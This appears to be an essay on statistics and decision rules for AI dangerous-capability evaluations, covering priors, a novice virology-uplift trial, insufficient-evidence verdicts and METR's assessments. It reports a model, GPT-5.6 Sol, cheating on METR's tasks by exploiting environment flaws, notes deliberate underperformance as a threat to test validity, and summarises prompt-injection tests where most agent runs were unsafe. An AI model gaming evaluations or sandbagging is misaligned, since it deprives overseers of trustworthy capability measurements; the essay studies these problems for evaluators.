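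Efron and Morris's remedy is the limited-translation estimator, which caps how far an estimate can move from the raw result. With a cap of 0.68 standard deviations, the estimate for Clemente was .351, very close to the .346 he achieved. The same cap would keep the estimate for six successes in 40 at about 11%, well above the threshold. But the cap made the estimate for Thurman Munson worse. He started at .178 and then hit .316. Full shrinkage raised his estimate to .244, but the cap held it to .218. The cap would likewise underestimate a capable model that starts a safety test badly, so an evaluator should probably cap only the downward moves.

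The evaluator can also check whether the new model is comparable to the old ones. Under a Beta(2, 98) prior, six or more successes in 40 trials would happen only about once in 430 tests, so that result would be a good reason to abandon the prior. The check can't detect a capable model that fails every trial, because zero successes has a 51% chance under the same prior. The evaluator should therefore also compare the testing conditions. If the earlier models had worse tools or smaller token budgets, their success rates were too low, and any prior built from those rates will be too low as well.

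Of these remedies, only the trend prior makes it much harder to clear a model that fails every trial, and it depends on knowing the trend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* re-analyses METR's task results, for models up to GPT-5.2, with a method from educational testing. The method estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty together, so each model's results help show how hard the tasks are. The paper then fits four curves to the growth in ability, and all four fit the past about equally well. Models reach a one-month time horizon in September 2028 with steady exponential growth, in November 2027 with one kind of accelerating growth, and almost never with a curve that levels off.

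The four curves disagree less over the few months between one model and the next, so a prior based on the trend may be adequate for an ordinary successor. But all four are smooth, so none would forecast a sudden jump.

The re-analysis also shows how much a pooled estimate can depend on modelling choices. It put the leading model's 80% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds four times in five, at about 5 minutes for a randomly chosen task, compared with METR's figure of 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian model, which gave 80% horizons for recent AI models about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected the gap arose because the re-analysis included tasks whose human completion times were only estimates, which made difficulty look more variable. If the threshold had been an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, the verdict would have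 depended on the choice of statistical model.

An evaluator could reasonably use results from earlier models to decide where to test hardest or to interpret a surprising success. But it seems safer to issue a verdict of "absent" only if the new model's own trials meet the evidence minimum. Otherwise, weak results from a series of earlier models could lead the evaluator to clear a new one that nobody has properly tested.

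### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Pooling across related tasks avoids part of this problem, because the results all come from the same models. One example is the laboratory trial that CSIS cites. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to teach themselves five tasks. Together the tasks model how someone would make a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers.

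The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial around completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, far higher than the rates they observed. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

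The researchers therefore fitted a hierarchical model that covered all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. The estimated ratio rose to 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35) for the core sequence. For a typical task of this kind it was 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that AI helps at all. Pooling reversed the direction of the main estimate, mainly because participants with AI did better on most of the individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without.

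For the core sequence, pooling raised the bottom of the interval from 0.24 to 0.69, but lowered the top only from 2.62 to 2.35. The top matters more for a verdict of "absent", and even after pooling it is compatible with AI more than doubling a novice's chances. (Anthropic's cut-off of 2.8 for Claude Opus 4 isn't comparable, because it applied to scores for written plans.)

The null result shows that mid-2025 models did not enable most novices to do this work. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, and the 95% interval for their completion rate ends at about 13%, far below the 40% the researchers had planned for. The models may still have helped, since people with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and might have finished more often with more time. The result also doesn't show what a skilled user could do, because 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for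 a model to analyse. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst case. However, the trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would also have to do.

The pooled figures also warrant some caution. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and it assumes that AI's effects on the different tasks are related. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often gave them the wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Someone making a virus has to get through every stage, so good help with an easy stage may be of little use if the models fail at a harder one. An evaluator who used the ratio of 1.42 as a prior for a model released in late 2026 would also be assuming that more than a year of progress had made no difference.

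## The case for a formal result of insufficient evidence

The laboratory trial with 153 novices did not settle whether AI more than doubles a novice's chances of finishing the work. An evaluator who had to answer "present" or "absent" on that evidence would be guessing. A formal insufficient-evidence result would let the evaluator report that the evidence supports neither verdict. For the result to be formal, the evaluator has to define in advance what would lead to it and publish the result as openly as a verdict.

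### When declining costs less than a verdict

Engineers met this problem in pattern recognition, where a machine that sorts inputs into classes can also leave an input unsorted. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for abstaining in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that under this rule, the machine should abstain when the expected loss from its best guess is higher than the loss from abstaining.

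A safety evaluator can use the same rule. Let q be the probability that the capability is present, M the cost of a false clearance, F the cost of a false alarm and d the cost of declining. If correct verdicts cost nothing, the expected costs are:

- answering "absent": qM
- answering "present": (1 − q)F
- declining: d

Declining is the cheapest of the three when

d/M < q < 1 − d/F

Suppose a false clearance is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and declining is a fifth as bad as a false alarm. Then M = 100, F = 1 and d = 0.2, and the evaluator should decline whenever q is between 0.002 and 0.8. In the earlier example of 20 failed attempts, a 50% prior and a 10% success rate for a capable model gave a q of about 11%. The average loss would then be 10.8 for answering "absent", 0.89 for answering "present" and 0.2 for declining.

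The option to decline raises the standard for both verdicts. An evaluator who can't decline should switch from "absent" to "present" at q = F/(M + F), which is about 1% here. In the same example, that evaluator could clear the model after 44 straight failures, the number required when τ is 0.01, while an evaluator who can decline should wait for 59. The standard for "present" rises much more, from a probability of 1% to 80%. Readers could then assume that most models with a verdict of "present" have the capability.

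The evaluator doesn't need to know q exactly. If the upper limit is 0.8, values of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point about the simpler case in which both errors are equally serious.

But a large enough error in q can still lead to the wrong choice. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, and nobody has those in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer balances mistakes and refusals optimally when the probabilities contain errors. For dangerous capabilities, much of the error comes from the prior. In the earlier example of 40 straight failures, four priors gave probabilities from 0.7% to 61%. All four probabilities are inside the band from 0.2% to 80%, so the evaluator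 should decline whichever prior is right. After six successes in 40 trials, the same priors gave 61% to 99.6%, and only some of those probabilities support "present". A cautious evaluator could require a verdict to hold under every prior that a reasonable critic might defend.

### When the band disappears

As the loss from declining (d) rises, the two limits move towards each other and meet at d = MF/(M + F), which is 0.99 in the example. Above that value, one of the two verdicts always has a lower expected loss than declining. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) gives an equivalent condition, that two rejection thresholds (here d/M and d/F) must add up to no more than 1. If both errors have a loss of 1, the band disappears at d = 0.5, because a verdict chosen by coin toss would be wrong half the time and so have an expected loss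 of 0.5.

So far, d has been the same whether or not the model is dangerous. This is unrealistic if people can use the model while the question is open. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) includes thresholds for the case in which the cost of declining depends on the truth. Let d₁ be the cost of declining if the capability is present and d₀ the cost if it is absent. Declining is then cheapest when

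d₀/(M − d₁ + d₀) < q < (F − d₀)/(F − d₀ + d₁)

The table keeps M = 100 and F = 1. The costs of declining are illustrative.

| What happens after the evaluator declines | d₁ | d₀ | When declining is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer holds the model back for a short further test | 0.2 | 0.2 | q from 0.2% to 80% |
| A limited group uses the model during the test | 5 | 0.2 | q from 0.2% to 14% |
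| Everyone uses the model without extra safeguards | 100 | 0.2 | never |
| The developer applies the same safeguards as for "present", and nobody tests further | 0 | 1 | never cheaper than "present" |

Even a limited release makes a big difference to which answer is right. An evaluator who thinks the capability is as likely to be present as absent should decline in the first case but answer "present" in the second. In the last case, declining and answering "present" lead to the same expected loss at every value of q, so the third outcome doesn't change how the developer treats the model. Governments and other developers would still learn from it that nobody had established the capability.

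### What another test is worth

The downside of declining depends mainly on whether anyone can get better evidence. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) give tumour diagnosis as an example of a task where a classifier should be able to mark cases as doubtful, since mistakes are severe and a reliable answer takes scientific expertise. If an expert then examines the doubtful cases, the main downsides of declining are the delay and the expert's fee.

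Decision theorists measure the benefit of more evidence by how much it lowers the expected loss of the decision, which they call the value of information. For the evaluator who has seen 20 failures and puts q at 11%, the verdict with the lower expected loss is "present", at 0.89, so even a perfect test could lower the expected loss by no more than 0.89.

Suppose the evaluator can run another 40 attempts, and will answer "present" after any success and "absent" after none. A capable model would fail all 40 only 1.5% of the time. The probability that the model is capable and fails all 40 is therefore about 0.16%, which adds 0.16 to the expected loss if a missed capability carries a loss of 100. The information is worth 0.89 − 0.16, or 0.73. If the attempts and the delay add a loss of 0.04, the total for declining is 0.2, the figure in the first example. The remaining risk, and therefore d,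 would differ at other values of q.

More attempts can also be worth nothing. Suppose the prompt is so bad that even a capable model would succeed only once in 1,000 attempts. Then 20 failures lower q from 50% to 49.5%, and 40 more lower it to 48.5%. The evaluator would choose "present" whether the 40 extra attempts all failed or included a success, so running them can't change the decision. The evaluator should decline only if someone can supply a different kind of evidence, such as a better prompt or a result from a positive control.

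An evaluator who answers "present" at a probability of 48.5% is making a claim that is more likely false than true. If people outside the company will read the answer as a finding of fact, a false alarm also misleads them, and F should include that harm. Raising F to 10 moves the cut-off between the two verdicts from 1% to 9%. It also widens the band in which the evaluator should decline, because a fixed d is now small compared with either error.

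### Three definitions from 2026

Evaluators also need a definition of insufficient evidence that they can apply without agreeing on q. Srivastava's R-BED gives every claim about an AI system one of four statuses:

- Supported: adequate evidence backs the claim for a stated version, population, period and set of conditions. A claim about a rate also has to pass the upper-bound test, with the limit set in advance.
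- Refuted: the evidence shows that the system violated a required condition.
- Unresolved: the evidence falls short on something crucial, such as coverage, validity or the independence of the testers.
- Not applicable: someone has written a justification that a reviewer can check.

Srivastava illustrates the statuses with an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. The claim being tested is that a server check blocks refunds above a limit, with a tolerable failure rate of 10%. None of 25 forced attempts gets such a refund through, but the upper bound on the failure rate is 13.7%, so the claim is Unresolved. The company then adds an independent check, and a separate team makes 60 attempts, none of which succeeds. The upper bound falls to 6.0%, and the claim becomes Supported. Both bounds are two-sided, so they require more trials without a failure than the one-sided bound used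 for the earlier figure of 29.

In R-BED, a claim goes back to being Unresolved if a major change to the model invalidates the evidence, and it stays Unresolved until someone tests again. This suits verdicts of "absent", which better tools and further training can make obsolete. Srivastava also bars full deployment while a claim tied to severe or irreversible harm is Unresolved. However, R-BED has not been empirically validated, and Srivastava says it is an open question whether reviewers would agree on the statuses.

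Other evaluators use the third outcome for tests that went wrong. In *AGENTS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents act unsafely when an attacker plants instructions in their files, web pages or tools. They judge a run unsafe if it triggers any of the signals they specified beforehand. If it triggers none, they judge it safe when the records are good enough to show that nothing unsafe happened, and inconclusive when missing records or technical failures prevent a reliable judgement. A run that triggers a signal is still judged unsafe if other records are missing, which fits the general asymmetry between successes and failures.

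Of 6,560 runs, 4,461 were unsafe, 1,971 were safe and 128 were inconclusive. In 97 of the inconclusive runs, the agent's output files failed to export. An evaluator who didn't check for failed exports could easily have counted those runs as safe, since nobody had seen the agent do anything unsafe.

The check may still be too lenient. In 543 of the safe runs, Zhou, Ke and colleagues could not confirm that the agent encountered the planted instructions. Nothing unsafe happened in these runs, but that does not show the agent would have resisted the attack. Leaving those runs out, along with the inconclusive ones, raises the unsafe share from 68.0% to 75.8%. The equivalent in a capability test is a model that never reached the task because its tools crashed. An evaluator who counts that as a failure by the model makes a false clearance more likely.

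Palia and colleagues focus on whether the test measures the right thing. Reviewers classify the evidence for a claim as supporting, partially supporting, not supporting, contradicting or indeterminate, considering whether the test measures the risk in question, how well the scenarios cover it, whether the tested configuration matches the real one, and whether anyone verified the outcome independently. A test that finds no failures counts as evidence that a failure doesn't occur only if it comes with a justified population, a sampling procedure and an account of how often people will be exposed. If the evidence is indeterminate, the reviewers must repair the method or record "insufficient evidence" as the outcome of the decision.

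Palia and colleagues set no numerical boundaries between the five classes, so two careful reviewers could easily disagree. They argue that a record shouldn't include a threshold that nobody can defend. Omitting the boundaries is reasonable for a new kind of product risk, but it gives a developer more room to argue for a favourable class after seeing the results.

The three definitions guard against different mistakes. Suppose an evaluator has complete logs of 20 failed attempts at a harmful task. Zhou, Ke and colleagues' check would accept every run, because it applies to single runs and not to what a model can do in general. Under R-BED, a claim that the success rate is at most 10% would be Unresolved, because 20 trials are too few. Two thousand failures would be enough to support that claim, but Palia and colleagues would still ask whether the prompts resembled anything an attacker would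 try. An evaluator should probably require usable records, enough trials and a test that fits the threat.

### Two precedents from medicine

The US Preventive Services Task Force is an independent panel that advises American doctors on screening and other preventive care. It assesses the size of a service's net benefit and the certainty of the evidence. If certainty is low, it issues an "I statement", for insufficient evidence, however large the benefit appears to be. It gives a D, which advises against the service, only when it is at least moderately certain that the service has no net benefit or that the harms outweigh the benefits. Doctors can therefore tell a service that doesn't work from one that nobody has studied well enough.

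The panel has used I statements for some very common tests. In 2008, USPSTF's *Insufficient Evidence Statements for Screening of Large Population Sub-groups* included screening for prostate cancer in men, type 2 diabetes in adults and dementia in older people. A better review can also turn a verdict into an I statement. In 2004, USPSTF advised against screening adolescents for scoliosis, a curvature of the spine, but it later changed this advice to an I statement. According to *No Recommendation Is (at Least Presently) the Best Recommendation*, the 2004 advice came from a brief, low-quality review and the I statement from a much better one.

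The USPSTF originally presented this result as a recommendation, saying that the evidence was insufficient to recommend for or against a service. Doctors disliked this version. *Update on the Methods of the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force* (Petitti, Teutsch and colleagues, 2009) reports that some people called it "useless" or even "worse than useless". In focus groups, doctors and other primary care providers asked what they should do with individual patients.

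At a workshop in 2005, the panel considered adding a suggestion for or against the service to each I statement, but decided not to because doctors would then have routinely offered services without even moderate certainty that they help. It decided to stop calling the result a recommendation. Later, it decided to publish information on four subjects alongside the result, without combining them into an answer: how much suffering the service might prevent, what harm it might do, how much money and time it takes, and what other doctors currently do. A safety evaluator could likewise publish the severity of the possible harm and the cost of the safeguards without suggesting a verdict.

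Petitti and colleagues also consider why GRADE, another system for grading medical advice, has no equivalent of the I statement. They suggest that a patient who is already ill needs a decision about treatment, while a healthy person can go without an unproven test. An unreleased AI model is more like the healthy person, since the developer can hold it back, though at a commercial cost. Once the model is in use, doing nothing leaves any danger in place, so the evaluator is more like a doctor with a sick patient.

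The other precedent comes from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization. IARC's *Preamble* (2019) sorts the evidence from human studies into four categories. "Sufficient" evidence establishes that a substance causes cancer. "Limited" evidence makes a causal link credible, but chance, bias or some other factor could explain the findings. Evidence is "inadequate" if there are no human data, or if the studies are too poor, inconsistent or imprecise to show whether there is a link. The last category is "evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity".

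This last category is hard to reach because it requires several high-quality studies that cover the full range of known human exposures and consistently show no link. Their confidence intervals should be narrow, with upper limits below or close to the value for no effect. Even then, IARC limits the conclusion to the cancers, populations and exposures studied, and accepts that nobody can exclude a very small risk. The equivalent for a dangerous capability would be several good tests that cover the tools, budgets and skill levels of real attackers.

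The "limited" category would also be useful for AI. When METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early-warning threshold for automated R&D, it had a lot of evidence pointing towards "present". An evaluator with only three outcomes might have to report this the same way as a test whose logs had disappeared, while IARC's categories would separate the two.

### When readers take "insufficient" to mean "safe"

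IARC usually puts substances that fit none of its other groups into Group 3, "not classifiable". It warns that this "is not a determination of non-carcinogenicity or overall safety". *An interpretive review of consensus statements on clinical guideline development* finds a similar warning in medical guidance, that people shouldn't mistake inconclusive results for evidence of no effect.

There is some evidence that experts misread these results. The Community Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on public health programmes, also issues findings of insufficient evidence. Anita Ellis of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reports in the *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* that researchers and other important users often misunderstand them. Her agency and the National Institutes of Health wrote two guides to explain the findings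 and interviewed researchers and funders about them. Ellis's report doesn't establish that people take the findings to mean "safe", since researchers could also take them to mean that a programme doesn't work.

When a capability is dangerous, it matters even if developers only occasionally misread a declined verdict. For the evaluator who has seen 20 failures, with q at 11%, declining leads to a loss of 0.2 if the developer understands the result, but 10.8 if the developer releases the model as though the evaluator had cleared it. If the chance of such a misreading is more than about 6.5%, declining leads to a larger average loss than answering "present".

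Clearer wording might lower that chance. The evaluator could report that the model failed all 20 attempts, that the test can't rule out a success rate of up to about 14%, and that this is not a clearance. An inexpensive experiment could test whether developers and officials understand this wording better than a bare label. A firmer protection is a release rule such as Srivastava's, under which an Unresolved claim about severe harm can't count as a pass. If the public misread the result, it would then matter less, because the developer couldn't act on the misreading.

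### When declining is too easy

The record of the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) is the best evidence that evaluators can overuse a result of insufficient evidence. *An approximated one-quarter of IARC Group 3 (unclassifiable) chemicals fit more appropriately* (2019) counts 499 agents in Group 3 after 123 volumes of evaluations, nearly half of the total. Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic to humans", contained only caprolactam, which is used to make nylon. That evaluation, available in the IPCS INCHEM collection of chemical safety documents, relied on animal evidence because there were no human studies.

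The 2019 study examined a random sample of 100 agents from Group 3 and concluded that about a quarter belonged in Group 4. If that is right, IARC had enough evidence to give a reassuring answer about many substances but didn't. IARC has since dropped Group 4. It can still add a sentence saying that a substance is well studied and that there is no evidence of carcinogenic activity, but the substance stays in Group 3 with those that nobody has studied properly.

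A false clearance could ruin an evaluator's reputation, while declining does the evaluator almost no harm, since the developer and its users bear the delay. If d is 0.2 for society but feels like 0.01 to the evaluator, the band widens from 0.2%–80% to 0.01%–99%. The evaluator would then decline in many cases where a verdict would be better for everyone else.

One remedy is to also require the evaluator to issue a verdict when the test meets the evidence minimum and the results satisfy the rule for that verdict. Someone else should set the penalties the rule assigns to each outcome, because an evaluator who chooses them could make the range of results that lead to no verdict as wide as it likes.

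The evaluator should also have to say what evidence would settle the question. *U.S. Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) Insufficient Evidence (I) Statements*, a list from the US National Institutes of Health, does something like this by setting out the research needed to resolve each statement. For screening women for a swollen abdominal aorta, it lists the need for data on the size at which surgeons should operate, since these swellings may rupture at a smaller size in women than in men. A safety evaluator could add the cost of the missing test and a date for a new decision. If no affordable test could change the answer, the evaluator should state this in the report so that nobody delays a decision to wait for one.

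A limit on how often evaluators may decline is less promising. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* proposes limiting the rate of refusals when nobody knows how serious each kind of error is. This could work for a machine that sorts thousands of similar cases. But an evaluator who sees five frontier models in a year might have good reason to decline on all five, and a limit would force at least one guess. It would be better to have outsiders re-examine a sample of past results, as the 2019 study did for IARC.

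Palia and colleagues want each record to name the person who accepted the remaining uncertainty. Naming someone makes it harder for a developer to treat an insufficient-evidence result as nobody's responsibility. Palia and colleagues also warn that records can become "compliance theater" if organisations reward people for filling them in rather than for sound reasoning.

An evaluator can decline to issue a verdict and still give firm advice. According to *An interpretive review of consensus statements on clinical guideline development*, GRADE lists five situations in which a strong recommendation may be justified despite low confidence in the evidence. One is a life-threatening condition for which weak evidence suggests that a treatment helps. The evaluator with 20 failures could similarly report that the evidence is insufficient and strongly recommend keeping the safeguards on until the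 model has failed another 39 attempts.

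## The case for a judgement on all the evidence when a test fails

An evaluator whose test has failed may still know a lot about the model from the developer's own scores, the record of earlier models, and the mistakes testers saw it make. The evaluator can therefore reject the measurement and still reach a conclusion. METR did this in June 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated so often in METR's main test that its score was nearly uninformative.

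### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR wanted to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks. Skilled professionals have attempted most of the same tasks, so METR knows roughly how long each one takes a person. It then fits a logistic curve to the results, which has the form

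P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β is the model's slope.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. By cheating, METR means raising the score by exploiting flaws in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbids. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

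| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard practice | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | beyond 270 hours | not given |

The lowest estimate is about a day and a half of human work, and the highest is nearly seven 40-hour weeks. It isn't obvious which is closest to the truth. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can make the model look weaker than it is. Counting it as a success credits the model with an ability it hasn't shown. When METR left the attempts out, it had no data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative.

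METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. More runs of the same kind would probably have narrowed the intervals, but METR would still have had to choose among the three numbers. METR also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so even the amount of cheating depends partly on the test.

METR nevertheless concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It based this conclusion on the other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It therefore did not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research and development (R&D), or that the model met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. This amounts to a verdict of "absent" without a measurement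 that METR trusted.

The conclusion seems reasonable, mainly because the threshold is so high. GPT-5.6 Sol could have been two or three times better than the trend predicted and still been far from replacing a company's researchers. If the threshold had been a time horizon of 40 hours, the same evidence would not have supported a verdict either way.

METR had much stronger evidence about an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated that model's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The estimate was on trend, so the measurement and the trend supported each other, and the top of the range was less than five times the bottom. For GPT-5.6 Sol with the cheating left out, the top was nearly 900 times the bottom, so any judgement had to rest almost entirely on the trend and OpenAI's scores.

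### Tasks that became too easy

METR would have had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol even if the model had never cheated. On 8 May 2026, METR added a notice to its results page warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it was then using. Two of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are far above that limit, and the interval around the third extends well past it.

The formula for the curve shows why long horizons are hard to measure. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of eight-hour tasks, and almost none of the suite's tasks are longer. Rearranging the formula gives h = 8 × 4^(1/β), so the time horizon is 16 hours if β is 2, 32 hours if β is 1, and 128 hours if β is 0.5. To find out which is right, the evaluator needs longer tasks, including some that the model fails.

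In a February progress report, METR (2026) had already described its newly expanded suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models passed most of it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and attributes the wide interval to saturation. She adds that METR had few very long tasks and more often had to guess how long a person would need for them. Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. When METR (2026) corrected one modelling mistake, the estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for earlier models changed less.

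Running the same tasks more times adds little information. METR reports that on tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded about half the time on each mixed task, the correlation between runs on the same task is about 0.67. Six runs on a task then give only about as much information as 1.4 independent results, and no number of runs could give more than 1.5. METR needs more tasks, but it is expensive to write long ones and have people attempt them.

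METR also evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June. METR (2026) gave it 38 hard software tasks, among the hardest METR had, in the hope of quickly finding an upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and it failed too few for METR to find an upper bound. METR said that it would have to develop more hard tasks to get a bound from testing alone.

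METR still judged that the model was likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects lasting several weeks. The results were consistent with roughly on-trend progress, and a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic suggested the same. But METR said that a more confident assessment would take more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer. This statement is weaker than the one about GPT-5.6 Sol, and in it METR told readers what was missing.

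METR published new measurements in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from tests of public models, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended tasks. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

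The longer tasks should let the suite measure more capable models, at least for a while. The open-ended tasks address a different weakness of the old suite, which consisted mostly of tasks a computer could mark. They also make the results depend on human graders, and METR's graders have their own views about what makes an evaluation useful. The open-ended tasks are probably still worth including, since research involves choosing what to work on, and neatly specified problems can't test that.

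### Trends, developers and observed weaknesses

If METR's judgements rest on evidence other than the failed measurement, they are only as good as that evidence. The trend in time horizons is probably the best part of it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis by a pseudonymous blogger, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do METR's tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, but an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change how fast they grow. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger professionals on the harder tasks, which would distort the trend too.

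The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR (2026) moved to its expanded suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Over a year, that is the difference between a tenfold and a seventeenfold increase in time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that tasks which take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks which take 2 minutes. A jump in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold, so a steady trend in time horizons could hide uneven growth in ability.

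A forecast based on the trend has already gone wrong in 2026. In January, the long-run trend implied a leading time horizon of 20 hours or less by the end of the year, and Cotra raised that to about 24 hours in her forecast. The record was then about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours, when the long-run trend implied between six and seven. By March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative. A twofold error hardly matters when judging whether a model can replace all of a company's researchers, but it could easily change the answer to whether AI has doubled the pace of their work. This may be why METR was fairly firm about full automation in June and much less firm about Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold in November.

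Developers supply most of the other evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR had access to the model for ten business days and ran only a few tests of its own. It also had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, which it tested on five tasks (METR, 2026). METR said its work on Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so Anthropic could not fairly present it as an outside verdict.

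The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2 rested on even less evidence. METR (2026) believed that the model was substantially better than its predecessor at tasks with checkable answers. It based this mostly on what Anthropic had told it and on one task, a constrained version of a popular AI research competition. METR was "uncertain" but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI R&D. It wrote these observations in September and, when they came out in November, referred readers to its later assessment of Anthropic, which drew on much more internal information. The extra access seems to have been more useful than more runs on the same tasks would have been.

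Developers can also influence what an outside evaluator publishes. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to their review, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. For its November assessment of Anthropic, METR had agreed with the company that it could disclose whether anything had been redacted and whether the findings depended on the redacted material, so readers could at least see how much of the argument they were taking on trust.

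METR's updated review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how limited the evidence from inside a company can be. The capability finding there rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. If 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, up to 17% of their colleagues could still disagree, by the same formula that gives 13.9% for 20 failed attempts. A survey of 160 would be more precise, but if everyone at the company uses the same tools and has seen the model attempt the same kinds of work, they could all be wrong in the same way. People may also misjudge how much a tool helps them, and surveying more of them wouldn't correct that.

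Observed weaknesses are a useful check on both the trend and the developer, because testers see them directly. Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. On an open-ended research task, METR saw it choose poor measures of success and prioritize the wrong information. Automating research would require overcoming these failings, so they are better evidence against full automation than a middling score on short coding problems. However, they were observed under only one form of elicitation. A second model that checks the first one's choice of measures might remove some of them, so evaluators should try such fixes before relying on a weakness.

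### What more trials cannot fix

An advocate of fixed minimums or sequential testing could reply that METR only needed a better experiment. This is right if the doubt comes from too few trials.

But suppose the true rate with good tools is 30%, and the evaluator's poor tools bring the measured rate down to 20%. After 10,000 trials, the 95% interval runs from about 19.2% to 20.8%, so the evaluator is nearly certain of the wrong answer. The same happens if the test measures the wrong skill or the model underperforms on purpose. More trials reduce the sampling error but not these errors.

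This can be put in terms of likelihood ratios. Let v be the probability that the test is valid, in the sense that a capable model would succeed on it at some rate p. If the test is invalid, assume that even a capable model always fails. A model without the capability always fails too. After n failures in a row, the likelihood ratio for the capability being present is

v(1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − v)

The first term shrinks towards zero as the evaluator runs more trials, but 1 − v stays the same. For a p of 10%, the ratios are:

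| Probability that the test is valid | After 20 failures | After 60 failures | After 300 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.12 | 0.002 | almost 0 |
| 90% | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An evaluator who is 90% sure that the test is valid can never get the ratio below 0.1, however many clean trials they run. The regulator in the earlier example, who wanted a ratio of 0.01, would need to be at least 99% sure. The calculations behind fixed minimums and sequential tests mostly set v to 100%. That is reasonable for deciding how many trials to run, but it leaves out the possibility that the test is invalid, which is often the larger source of doubt.

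The evaluator can get past this limit by raising v or by adding a different kind of evidence. Ways to raise v include showing that the test finds the capability in a positive control, improving the elicitation, and writing new tasks, as METR did. If a second line of evidence also has a ratio of 0.1, the two together give a ratio of 0.01, as long as they wouldn't fail for the same reason.

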